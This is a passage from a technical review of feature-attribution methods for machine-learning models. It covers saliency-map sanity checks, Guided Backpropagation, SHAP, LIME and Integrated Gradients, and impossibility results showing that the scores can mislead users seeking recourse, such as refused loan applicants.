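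They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. The edge detector's output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that edges naturally stand out to people. A map that outlines the object will therefore look sensible whether or not it reflects the network.

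### Why Guided Backpropagation draws edges

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained the resemblance mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They began with a network that has random weights and consists of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. At each position, a filter multiplies its weights w by the image patch y beneath it, and the unit for that position is on if the total, w·y, is positive. Each unit feeds the output for class k through another weight, V.

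The ordinary gradient adds up V × w over all the units that are on. In a random network, V is negative as often as positive, so the terms largely cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the terms with negative V. It therefore adds up, with positive coefficients only, the filters for which w·y is positive. Random filters point in all directions, but these all point to the same side as y, and their average points along y itself. The method thus rebuilds each patch, and the map for every class k is approximately the input image (up to scale):

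s_k(x) ≈ x

The approximation requires many filters compared with the number of pixels each one covers. For filters of 3 × 3 colour pixels, Nie and colleagues calculated that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. A network in which every unit connects to every pixel would need far more, and they got only noise from one with 4,096 hidden units.

Training matters because filters in the first layer of a trained network mostly detect edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more, leaving a partial copy of the image, mostly outlines. The fully connected layers near the output add almost nothing. In VGG-16, another image classifier, the maps looked almost the same whether these layers had trained or random weights. The class made little difference either. When Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the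 network classified it as a "busby", the gradient map changed a great deal but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

Sixt and colleagues found a related weakness in other methods that alter the backward pass, including several versions of LRP. These methods start with a list of numbers that picks out the class and multiply it by one matrix per layer. Some rules allow only positive entries in the matrices. Suppose each layer uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the lists for two classes start as (1, 0) and (0, 1). After three layers, the lists are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which are nearly the same.

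| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) |
| 5 | (122, 121) | (121, 122) |

After five layers, the two lists are almost proportional, so the maps look the same once the software rescales them. Sixt and colleagues proved that such products generally converge in this way, which gradually erases the influence of the later layers. In tests on 200 photographs, the affected methods produced almost identical maps for the correct class and for a random one, with an SSIM very close to 1, compared with between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

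The basic LRP rule avoids this problem because it is equivalent to gradient × input, which keeps negative numbers. DeepLIFT avoids it because its positive and negative contributions affect each other as they pass back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Ordinary gradient methods, LIME and SHAP don't have the problem. The researchers suggest that few people noticed it because the standard test images contain a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

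The later paper *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps show the input information the network uses, rather than scores for the inputs. If so, the maps may still be useful as pictures, but their values are not the contributions of individual pixels.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a trained network and a random one can produce similar maps because of the choice of images. Each picture in the digit dataset shows one digit on a blank background. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may also respond to it because the rest of the picture is blank. If so, the similarity between their maps is not evidence against the method.

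Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the relevant part of the image was known, as in tests with planted features. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell these from whole digits. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images, and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the first kind of object. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, it highlighted the object that determined the label.

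These results show that Guided Backpropagation depends on the weights, but they are compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with one in which all layers were random, including the convolutional layers, which shape the map, so they did not show that the method responds to the last layers. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes that a failed test applies to the combination of method, network and task tested, and does not show that the method ignores the weights in general.

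Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the tests measure change. SSIM depends on how closely two maps vary together, so it is very low for two maps of unrelated noise. A method that returned new random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent result. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain their success on these tests.

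Their other objection is that randomising the top layers should leave parts of a faithful map unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its outputs remained significantly correlated with the original ones, so the maps should have been similar too.

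They also covered parts of photographs with blurred patches and checked how well the scores predicted the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, whereas in the randomisation tests the gradient had done better than Guided Backpropagation. Some of these researchers helped to invent LRP and so had a stake in the outcome, but their point about noise is mathematical, and anyone can check it.

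The objections make the tests less reliable for ranking methods. Drawing the same map for "cat" and "dog" is still a failure, because it happens in a network whose weights have not been randomized. The argument about lower layers also no longer applies once those layers are randomized too.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two changes to the test. One averages the maps over several samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes after researchers randomise the whole network. An earlier version of the work, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), reported that these changes made the test more reliable.

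Researchers still use the original test, though usually alongside others. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and finds that randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 barely changes the scores from a method called SplitLRP, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Sarpong and Commey consider the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still not help with the user's task.

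### Same predictions, different scores

Classifiers usually compute one number per class, called a logit, and then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If zᵢ is the logit for class i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

As Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, note, most attribution methods explain the logit rather than the probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out a problem with this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Suppose someone adds the same function g(x) to every logit. The new probability is

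exp(zᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(zᵢ) / [exp(g) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)] = pᵢ

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g) cancels. But it changes the gradient of logit i from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g. Since g can be any smooth function, the gradient can be made to look like almost anything.

For example, suppose a classifier has two classes, with logits 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ and 0. At (1, 1), the gradient of the first logit is (5, 2), so x₁ seems more important. Adding g = −3x₁ + 5x₂ to both logits leaves every probability unchanged, but the gradient of the first logit becomes (2, 7), so x₂ seems more important. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the Integrated Gradients and Shapley values for that logit both change from (4, 1) to (1, 6).

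This is consistent with implementation invariance, because the axiom applies only when the explained outputs are equal, and here the logits differ. But a user who cares about the predicted class probably doesn't care about g. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly constrain g. A simple remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, or the logarithm of a probability, since g cancels in both.

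Implementation invariance requires that two networks get the same scores if they give the same output for every input. This suits someone who only cares about inputs and outputs, but someone studying the layers in between may want to tell the networks apart. Morcos and Leavitt have reservations about implementation invariance for this reason.

A change in how the data is encoded can also alter the scores. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant to the input images and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it. The new network processed the shifted images exactly as the old one had processed the originals, but many methods gave different scores.

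For example, a model that computes f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ outputs 5 at (1, 1). If we add 1 to both inputs and use a new model that subtracts 1 from each before applying f, the new model also outputs 5 at (2, 2).

| Method | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (5, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Gradient × input | (5, 2) | (10, 4) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (4, 1) | (6, 0) |
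| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted with the data | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |

The differences arise because zero represents a different input after the shift. In the new encoding, (0, 0) corresponds to the original point (−1, −1), where the output is −1, so the Integrated Gradients scores account for a rise of 6 instead of 5. The last row shows that moving the baseline with the data solves the problem. Software that always uses zero as the baseline will give scores that depend on how someone happened to scale the data.

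The scores can also change greatly when the input changes only slightly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, altered photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference. The networks predicted the same class as before, but the saliency maps changed greatly. Small random changes had some effect on the maps, and changes that the researchers designed to alter them had a much larger one.

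A function of one input can behave in the same way. Take

f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x)

The function f(x) = x + sin(1000x)/1000 has the derivative 1 + cos(1000x), which swings between 0 and 2. Between x = 0 and x ≈ 0.003, the derivative falls from 2 to 0 while the output changes by only about 0.003. The gradient is correct at both points, but it reflects a ripple too small to matter to anyone using the prediction. The instability here comes from the function, and the method's shortcoming is that it measures only an extremely small neighbourhood. SmoothGrad would average out the ripple and give x a score close to 1 if its noise covered many waves.

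People can also manipulate the scores. Sixt and colleagues cite work in which researchers built a biased classifier whose LIME and SHAP scores would mislead an auditor.

### Why methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied several popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and gradient methods, to the same trained models. The methods often produced substantially different top features and rankings. They also talked to people who used the methods at work, who had no principled way to decide which method to believe.

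Koenen and Wright reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS, a dataset about predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They then asked whether some methods were simply worse than others, and concluded that the methods mostly measure effects against different baselines. One of their simulations used an outcome with this formula, plus noise:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄

The average value of X₂ was 2. When X₂ equals 2, a method with a baseline of zero should give it a score of about 2, while a method that uses the average case as its baseline should give it about 0. Both scores are correct, but X₂ may come near the top of one ranking and at the bottom of the other. Plain gradients measure something different, since the gradient for X₂ is about 1 whatever the value of X₂.

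In further simulations, Koenen and Wright compared the scores with the true effect of each feature across 1,000 test cases. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley-based methods correlated strongly with the true effects if the data was centred or the baseline was the average. Plain gradients correlated poorly with the true effects, but were very good at separating features that affected the outcome from features that did not. A user could therefore rank gradients among the best methods or among the worst, depending on the task.

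This explanation covers only part of the disagreement. The simulated features were uncorrelated and did not interact, so each had a separate true effect. When features interact, methods can disagree even if they use the same baseline, as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value did on x₁²x₂. Correlated features cause further disagreement because methods fill in missing values differently.

### Models that agree on the answer

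A similar problem arises when the method stays the same and the model varies. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four models made of decision trees and one linear model on each of 24 datasets. The models had similar average accuracy, from 79.2% for the linear model to 82.7% for the best tree model. Thackshanaramana compared the models' SHAP scores in 93,510 pairs, using only test cases for which all five models predicted the same class.

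The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the pairs. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear model. A second comparison also included neural networks.

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
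| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

The study examined 200 people in an income dataset for whom a tree model and the linear model made the same prediction. The two models' top three features differed for 99.5% of these people. The tree model mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, and the linear model on education, sex and age. A fairness auditor using the linear model's scores would have questioned the role of sex, while one auditing the tree model might not have.

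Thackshanaramana attributes the difference to interactions. A linear model adds up separate contributions, so the SHAP score of feature j is its weight times its value minus its average, wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), whatever values the other features take. A tree can split first on one feature and then on another, so a feature's score can depend on the values of other features.

The study calls its models "prediction-equivalent", but they agree only on the predicted class. One might give a defendant a 51% chance of reoffending and the other 95%. They are different functions, so a method that depends on the model should give them different scores. The size of the gap between the scores is also uncertain, because the study used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for the linear model, which may explain part of it. In another experiment, two runs of the same tree method with different random seeds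 had a correlation of exactly 1.000, which the study takes as proof that training noise played no part. But that method makes no random choices at its default settings, so changing the seed probably had no effect.

The neural networks better show how training noise affects the scores. More than a third of the pairs had a correlation below 0.5, even though both models were of the same kind. Another model that gives the same answers may have different scores, so a list of scores explains one trained model and cannot establish which features matter in the world.

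### A column and its exact copy

Exact copies show the difference between explaining a model and explaining the data. Suppose a table has two columns, x₁ and x₂, that always contain the same value, 0 or 1, each half of the time. Here are three models whose outputs are identical for every row:

- A uses only the first column: x₁
- B uses only the second: x₂
- C averages them: (x₁ + x₂)/2

For a row where both columns are 1, each model outputs 1, which is ½ above its average output. The SHAP scores for that row must therefore add up to ½.

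The interventional scores depend on which columns the model reads. They are (½, 0) for model A, (0, ½) for model B and (¼, ¼) for model C. The conditional scores are (¼, ¼) for all three models, because whichever column comes first reveals the other and so raises the average to 1.

So for model A, the copy, x₂, gets a score of zero under the interventional version and half of the total under the conditional version. Suppose x₂ is a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, and x₁ is a postcode that matches it perfectly. The interventional score for ethnicity is correctly zero, because model A never uses that column. But that zero may mislead someone worried about discrimination, since the predictions follow ethnicity exactly. The conditional scores reflect this connection, but cannot show which column the model uses.

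Conditional scores also depend on the number of copies. If the table contains nine copies of x₁, the ten columns share the 0.5 equally, so the score of x₁ drops from 0.5 to 0.05 although the model has not changed. A user looking for large scores might then overlook x₁. Interventional scores would stay at 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for the copies.

### Counterexamples from logic

The copied-column example depends on correlated features, but Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Shapley values can also mislead when features are independent. They use a definition of relevance from logic. A set of input features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any of its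 features were removed. Huang and Marques-Silva show that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

Two small Boolean functions show how this happens. We assume that every combination of zeros and ones is equally common, and write v(S) for the average output when the features in S are fixed.

The first function outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1. At the input (1, 0), fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees the output, so x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is ¾ with nothing fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, ½ with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley values are therefore ⅜ for x₁ and −⅛ for x₂, so the irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. This score is meaningful, because learning that x₂ is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely when x₁ is unknown, but it doesn't show which features guarantee the prediction.

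The second function is a switch that outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. At (1, 1, 1), it outputs 1.

| Features fixed at 1 | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | ½ |
| x₁ | ½ |
| x₂ | ¾ |
| x₃ | ¾ |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | ½ |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1 |
| all | 1 |

x₁ is relevant because fixing x₁ and x₂ together guarantees the output, while fixing either alone does not. It also decides which of the other two inputs the function uses. But the Shapley values are (0, ⅜, ⅛), so x₁ scores zero. Its effects cancel because it adds ¼ when it is fixed after x₂ alone, subtracts ¼ when it is fixed after x₃ alone, and changes nothing when it is fixed first or last. A zero score therefore does not mean that the model ignores an input. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems raise a related doubt about using scores to predict the effect of changes.

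Huang and Marques-Silva at first treated such cases as evidence against Shapley values in general. In later work with Letoffe, *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), they blamed the value function instead. They proposed several replacements, some of which provably avoid the problems they had found. One sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise.

With this value function, the scores for the first example are (1, 0), so the irrelevant feature gets zero. The scores for the switch are (⅙, ⅔, ⅙). Input x₂ scores highest because it belongs to both minimal sufficient sets, while x₁ and x₃ belong to one each. These scores divide credit for guaranteeing the prediction, so they no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

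They also take a lot of computation. The average output can be estimated from a random sample of cases, but a guarantee must hold in every case. With 30 Boolean inputs and 5 fixed, that means checking 2²⁵ (about 34 million) cases, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. Without one, a user may have to accept scores based on averages, even though those scores do not identify which inputs guaranteed the prediction.

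## Can the scores tell a user what happens when an input changes?

People often use attribution scores to predict how a model would respond to a different input. A rejected loan applicant may see a large negative score for income and conclude that a higher income would help. A developer may see a score near zero for the watermark on a photograph and conclude that the classifier ignores watermarks. Bilodeau and colleagues call these tasks recourse and spurious-feature detection. They proved that neither conclusion follows from the score if the method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. These inferences can fail even when the inputs don't interact.

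### The user's conclusion as a hypothesis test

The user chooses an example x, an input feature j and a distance δ, and asks how the output behaves when xⱼ moves by up to δ in either direction while the other features stay the same. For recourse, the null hypothesis could be that the output falls as xⱼ rises, and the alternative that the output rises with xⱼ. For spurious features, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. The user sees only the scores, so the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis depends only on them.

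The specificity of such a test is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. Both are 1 for a perfect test. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a biased coin, rejecting 30% of the time, has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two add up to 1 for any coin, and Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing.

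Their theorem makes two assumptions. One is that the method is complete and linear, though linearity only has to hold for models without interactions. The other is that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, which ordinary ReLU networks can represent. Every test based on the scores then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Both rates are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis, so the theorem means that a user who knows nothing else about the model has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing.

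### Same score, opposite behaviour

A function with a single input shows why. Completeness fixes its score at f(x) − f(x′), so every complete method gives the same answer. Take the example x = 0 and the baseline x′ = −1. The function f(x) = x outputs 0 and −1 at these points, so its score is 1. A second function, equal to 3x + 2 for x < −½ and −x for x ≥ −½, has the same outputs at both points and therefore the same score. But increasing x slightly from 0 raises the first function's output and lowers the second's.

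Integrated Gradients gets 1 for the second function by averaging a slope of 3 over half of the path and a slope of −1 over the other half. The function is not exotic either. For every x from −1 upward, a network with two hidden units computes it:

3 × ReLU(x + 1) − 4 × ReLU(x + ½) − 1

Other functions with a bend at −½ cause trouble for spurious-feature detection.

| From −½ upward | Below −½ | Behaviour near 0 | Score at 0 |
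|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | rises | 1 |
| −x | 3x + 2 | falls | 1 |
| 0 | 2x + 1 | flat | 1 |
| x | −x − 1 | rises | 0 |

The function in the third row gets a score of 1 although small changes to the input don't affect its output, and the function in the last row gets 0 although they do. Any score is possible, even among functions that are identical near the example. If a function equals x from −½ upward, giving it a slope of 2c − 1 below −½ produces a score of c. A slope of 199, for example, produces a score of 100.

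The theorem follows from such pairs. Suppose a test rejects the null hypothesis "the output falls" with probability p when the score is 1. The function x and the function that falls near 0 have equal scores, so the test rejects with probability p for both. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so they add up to at most 1.

The argument extends to any number of inputs. If a model adds up a separate function of each input, linearity gives each input the score of its own function, and another function with the same score can replace one of these functions. Such a model has no interactions, so these errors are separate from those that joint effects cause.

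Using a dataset as the baseline doesn't help. The score is then the output minus the average output over the dataset, and the model's behaviour on distant cases can still change that average. The construction fails only if all the baseline values lie within the distance δ that the user cares about. Baselines are usually far from the example because they represent the absence of its features.

The score of 1 is still correct as a comparison with the baseline, but the loan applicant wants a comparison with someone who earns slightly more. Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods partly by the question "Compared to what?", and for SHAP and Integrated Gradients the answer is the baseline.

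### Polynomials and trained networks

Scores can mislead even for smooth functions, which don't have the precisely placed bends of the functions in the table that real models may also lack. For x² with a baseline of −1, the score is x² − 1, which is negative for every x between −1 and 1. A user would conclude that raising x lowers the output throughout that range, but x² rises for every x above 0, which is half of the range.

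Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real tabular and image data. They repeatedly trained a network to high accuracy, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features, and compared the conclusions drawn from those scores with the network's behavior. They checked whether the output rose or fell as a feature increased when testing recourse, and whether it changed with the feature at all when testing for spurious features.

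The results for recourse on tabular wine-quality data and for spurious features in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, both lay close to the line on which sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. Some tests were more than 50% accurate, but guessing can achieve that too when one answer is more common. For example, if the output varies in 80% of cases, always answering "varying" is right 80% of the time.

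These experiments matter more for practice than the theorem does, because nobody designed the networks to produce misleading scores. But the experiments cover particular datasets and definitions of "flat" and "nearby", so they don't show how often the scores would fail elsewhere.

### Eligibility rules for cancer trials

Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study by Liu and colleagues for drawing this kind of conclusion from Shapley values. The study introduced Trial Pathfinder, a tool that uses patient records to simulate completed lung-cancer trials under different eligibility rules. The tool measures each simulated trial's result by the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death with and without the treatment. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that a rule's Shapley value is the average change in the hazard ratio when that rule is added to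 the possible combinations of the others. Many common rules had little effect by this measure, which suggested that trials could drop them.

But dropping a rule from a particular trial can change the hazard ratio even if the rule's average effect is near zero. The rule might raise the ratio in combination with some rules and lower it with others, like the switch whose effects cancelled to give a Shapley value of zero.

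The study's main result is better supported. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that relaxing the rules doubled the number of eligible patients and reduced the hazard ratio by 0.05. The hazard ratio figure describes the outcome under the relaxed rules, so it doesn't depend on what the individual Shapley values mean.

### When scores do constrain the model

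The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because it is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients succeed at these tasks when the changes are small enough. For the function that falls near 0, the gradient at 0 is −1, which has the right sign and is the exact slope for any decrease in x of up to ½. But if x drops to −1, a user relying on the gradient would expect an output of +1, and the actual output is −1.

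The user usually doesn't know how small a change must be for the scores to predict its effect. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make this problem precise for tabular data. They consider a user who knows what kind of function the model is and what it outputs for one example. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs. They consider this necessary but far from sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

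Gradients can't tell a user what happens when an input changes if the model could be any differentiable function. The function could have almost any slope at the example and then bend back within a distance too small to contain any sampled input, much like the ripple in x + sin(1000x)/1000. Gradients become informative once the user knows a limit on how fast the slope can change. For example, if the gradient is 1 and the slope changes by at most 10 per unit of x, increasing x by t raises the output by at least t − 5t², so any increase of less than 0.2 must raise the output.

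Günther and colleagues proved a similar result for SHAP scores on decision trees. The scores are uninformative if the tree can be arbitrarily deep, but informative if the user knows a limit on its depth. Interventional SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with the example. A deep enough tree can put every sampled input in its own tiny region and produce any outputs there without affecting the scores. A tree of depth at most K has at most 2ᴷ regions, so it cannot do this once there are more sampled inputs than regions.

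The negative result holds even for models that add up one deep tree per feature. SHAP should do best on these models, because each feature's score is exactly its tree's output minus that tree's average output. The score is accurate, but it describes the tree at only one value of the feature. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, so collecting scores for more examples doesn't solve the problem.

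They think the scores can still serve as a heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. For high-risk uses, they recommend supplementing explanations with information such as how complex or stable the model is. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this recommendation, because a limit on model complexity would exclude many of the models the theorem relies on.

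### Changing the axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond to the theorem by arguing that the problem lies in the axioms. They show that any method satisfying the completeness, linearity and dummy axioms gives the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the remainder is small for models that are close to linear. They regard this as too restrictive and keep only linearity.

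Their own approach starts from the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They choose scores for these models, approximate any other continuous model by a sum of them, and add up their scores. In their two-input example, the score of x₁ is the model's output averaged over all values of x₂, with x₁ held at its actual value.

This choice doesn't help with recourse. With only one input, there is nothing to average over, so the score is the output f(x). The function that rises near 0 and the one that falls both output 0 there, so they would still get the same score. The framework permits other choices, including some existing methods. Dropping completeness removes the theorem's assumption, but a user would still have to show that a given choice works for the task.

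Even users who only want to know which of two features matters more may not get a stable answer. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. In its simulations, two correlated features with equal effects swapped places about half the time, as expected when neither order is correct. When the effects differed by 0.10, the features still swapped 48% of the time under one version of SHAP and 34% under another. An applicant deciding which of two related debts to pay off first could therefore get different advice from equally good models.

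### Recourse and stable scores can conflict

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved a limit on every attribution method, complete or not. They treat the list of scores as a direction in which the user could change the input. A method is recourse sensitive if following this direction achieves the user's goal whenever some change of limited size can achieve it. A method is robust if a tiny change in the input never makes the scores jump. For some continuous models, no method can have both properties, though each seems reasonable.

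Their illustration uses f(x) = x². Suppose a user can move x by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least ½. Moving right by 1 raises the output by 2x + 1, which is enough if x is at least −¼. Moving left by 1 raises it by 1 − 2x, which is enough if x is at most ¼. A recourse-sensitive score must be negative for x below −¼, where only moving left works, and positive for x above ¼, where only moving right works. If the score changes without jumps, it must be zero somewhere between −¼ and ¼. A score of zero doesn't tell the user which way to move, even though either way would work there.

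SmoothGrad, for example, is robust but does not always provide recourse. Its average score for x² is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, so at that point it doesn't indicate which way the user should change x.

Fokkema and colleagues also describe a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. The model measures this contrast as the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave useful maps, which showed that the background should be darker relative to the person. For another, the gradient methods, LIME and SHAP all gave flat maps. These did not help, because brightening or darkening every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged, even though darkening the background alone would have worked.

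For people seeking recourse, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first. One option is a counterfactual explanation, the nearest input that gets the desired result. It always provides recourse if recourse is possible, but when two acceptable inputs are equally near, a slight change in the user's input can switch the explanation from one to the other. Another option is to list all the directions that work. In the x² example, a user near 0 would learn that moving either left or right works, and the list could change more gradually from one user to the next.

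The conflict doesn't arise if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. The nearest acceptable input is then always unique, and the explanation never jumps. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most models people use in practice, because adding one squared term to a linear model can be enough to cause it.

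### What refused borrowers can change

In the United States, lenders must tell people the main reasons they were refused credit, and many lenders use SHAP or LIME scores to choose those reasons. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, checked whether reasons chosen this way help people get approved. They trained models on three public lending datasets and listed the four top-scoring features for each person a model refused. They call a feature responsive if the person could get approved by changing it alone.

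These are the results for logistic regression, as percentages of the people refused.

| Dataset | Could get approved by changing one feature | SHAP list includes such a feature | LIME list includes such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

On HELOC, a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained no responsive feature. That figure overstates SHAP's fault, because 59% of the refused applicants had no responsive feature. Of those who had one, SHAP listed one for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. Another 22.2% of the refused applicants could not get approved by any change that Cheon and colleagues allowed, but their SHAP and LIME lists still contained four reasons.

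The lists failed because they included features that people can't change, such as age, or can't change by enough. Leaving out the unchangeable features raised the share of useful SHAP lists on the German dataset from 0% to 34.9%, when 74.2% was possible. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain these failures, because logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, so increasing a given input always moves the score in the same direction.

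More flexible models also have the problem that the theorem describes. Cheon and colleagues trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on the Give Me Credit data. One applicant was using 99% of the available credit, and the model would have approved this person at 66% usage but not at 55%. Another had a monthly income of 4,100 and would have had to lower it by at least 581 to get approved through a change in income. Someone who saw "monthly income" on a list of reasons for the rejection would naturally try to earn more, which would not have worked for this applicant.

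### Querying the model directly

A user with a precise question can often answer it more simply by changing the input and running the model again. For the function that falls near 0, an input of −0.1 gives 0.1 and an input of 0.1 gives −0.1. These two runs show that the output falls as the input rises, which the user could not tell from the score of 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for spurious features. The user tries n random values of the feature within the distance δ and concludes that the model uses the feature if the output ever changes. A model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm, so the specificity is 1. If the output does change by at least ε somewhere in the range, and a known limit L on its slope rules out extremely narrow spikes, each try has at least some probability p of detecting a change. The sensitivity is then at least

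1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The probability p is proportional to ε/(Lδ), so small effects, steep models and wide ranges require more tries. If p is 0.02, 150 tries give a sensitivity of about 95%. For comparison, each LIME explanation in 2016 used 5,000 runs.

Cheon and colleagues apply the same idea to recourse. Their responsiveness score is the share of a person's possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused credit. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a score of ⅔. Adding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1, while age can't change and scores 0. A list based on these scores contains only features that can lead to approval, although the person still needs to know that reducing the number of loans to one wouldn't work.

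Querying the model directly shows the user only the effects of the changes they test. On HELOC, 36.8% of the people refused by the logistic regression could get approved only by changing two or more features together, and the number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of features changed. If 20 features can each take four other values, there are 80 ways to change one feature, 3,040 ways to change two and 72,960 ways to change three. For a photograph with thousands of pixels, trying every combination is impossible, so the user has to decide first which changes matter, such as removing the watermark.

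## Why can one score per feature not show that features act jointly?

A user who can't try every combination of changes can't learn from the scores which inputs to change together. The scores don't show this even when there are only two inputs. The table compares four functions of two inputs, with (1, 1) as the example and (0, 0) as the baseline. AND outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is.

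| Function | Formula | Output at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Shapley values and Integrated Gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | (½, ½) | (0, 0) |
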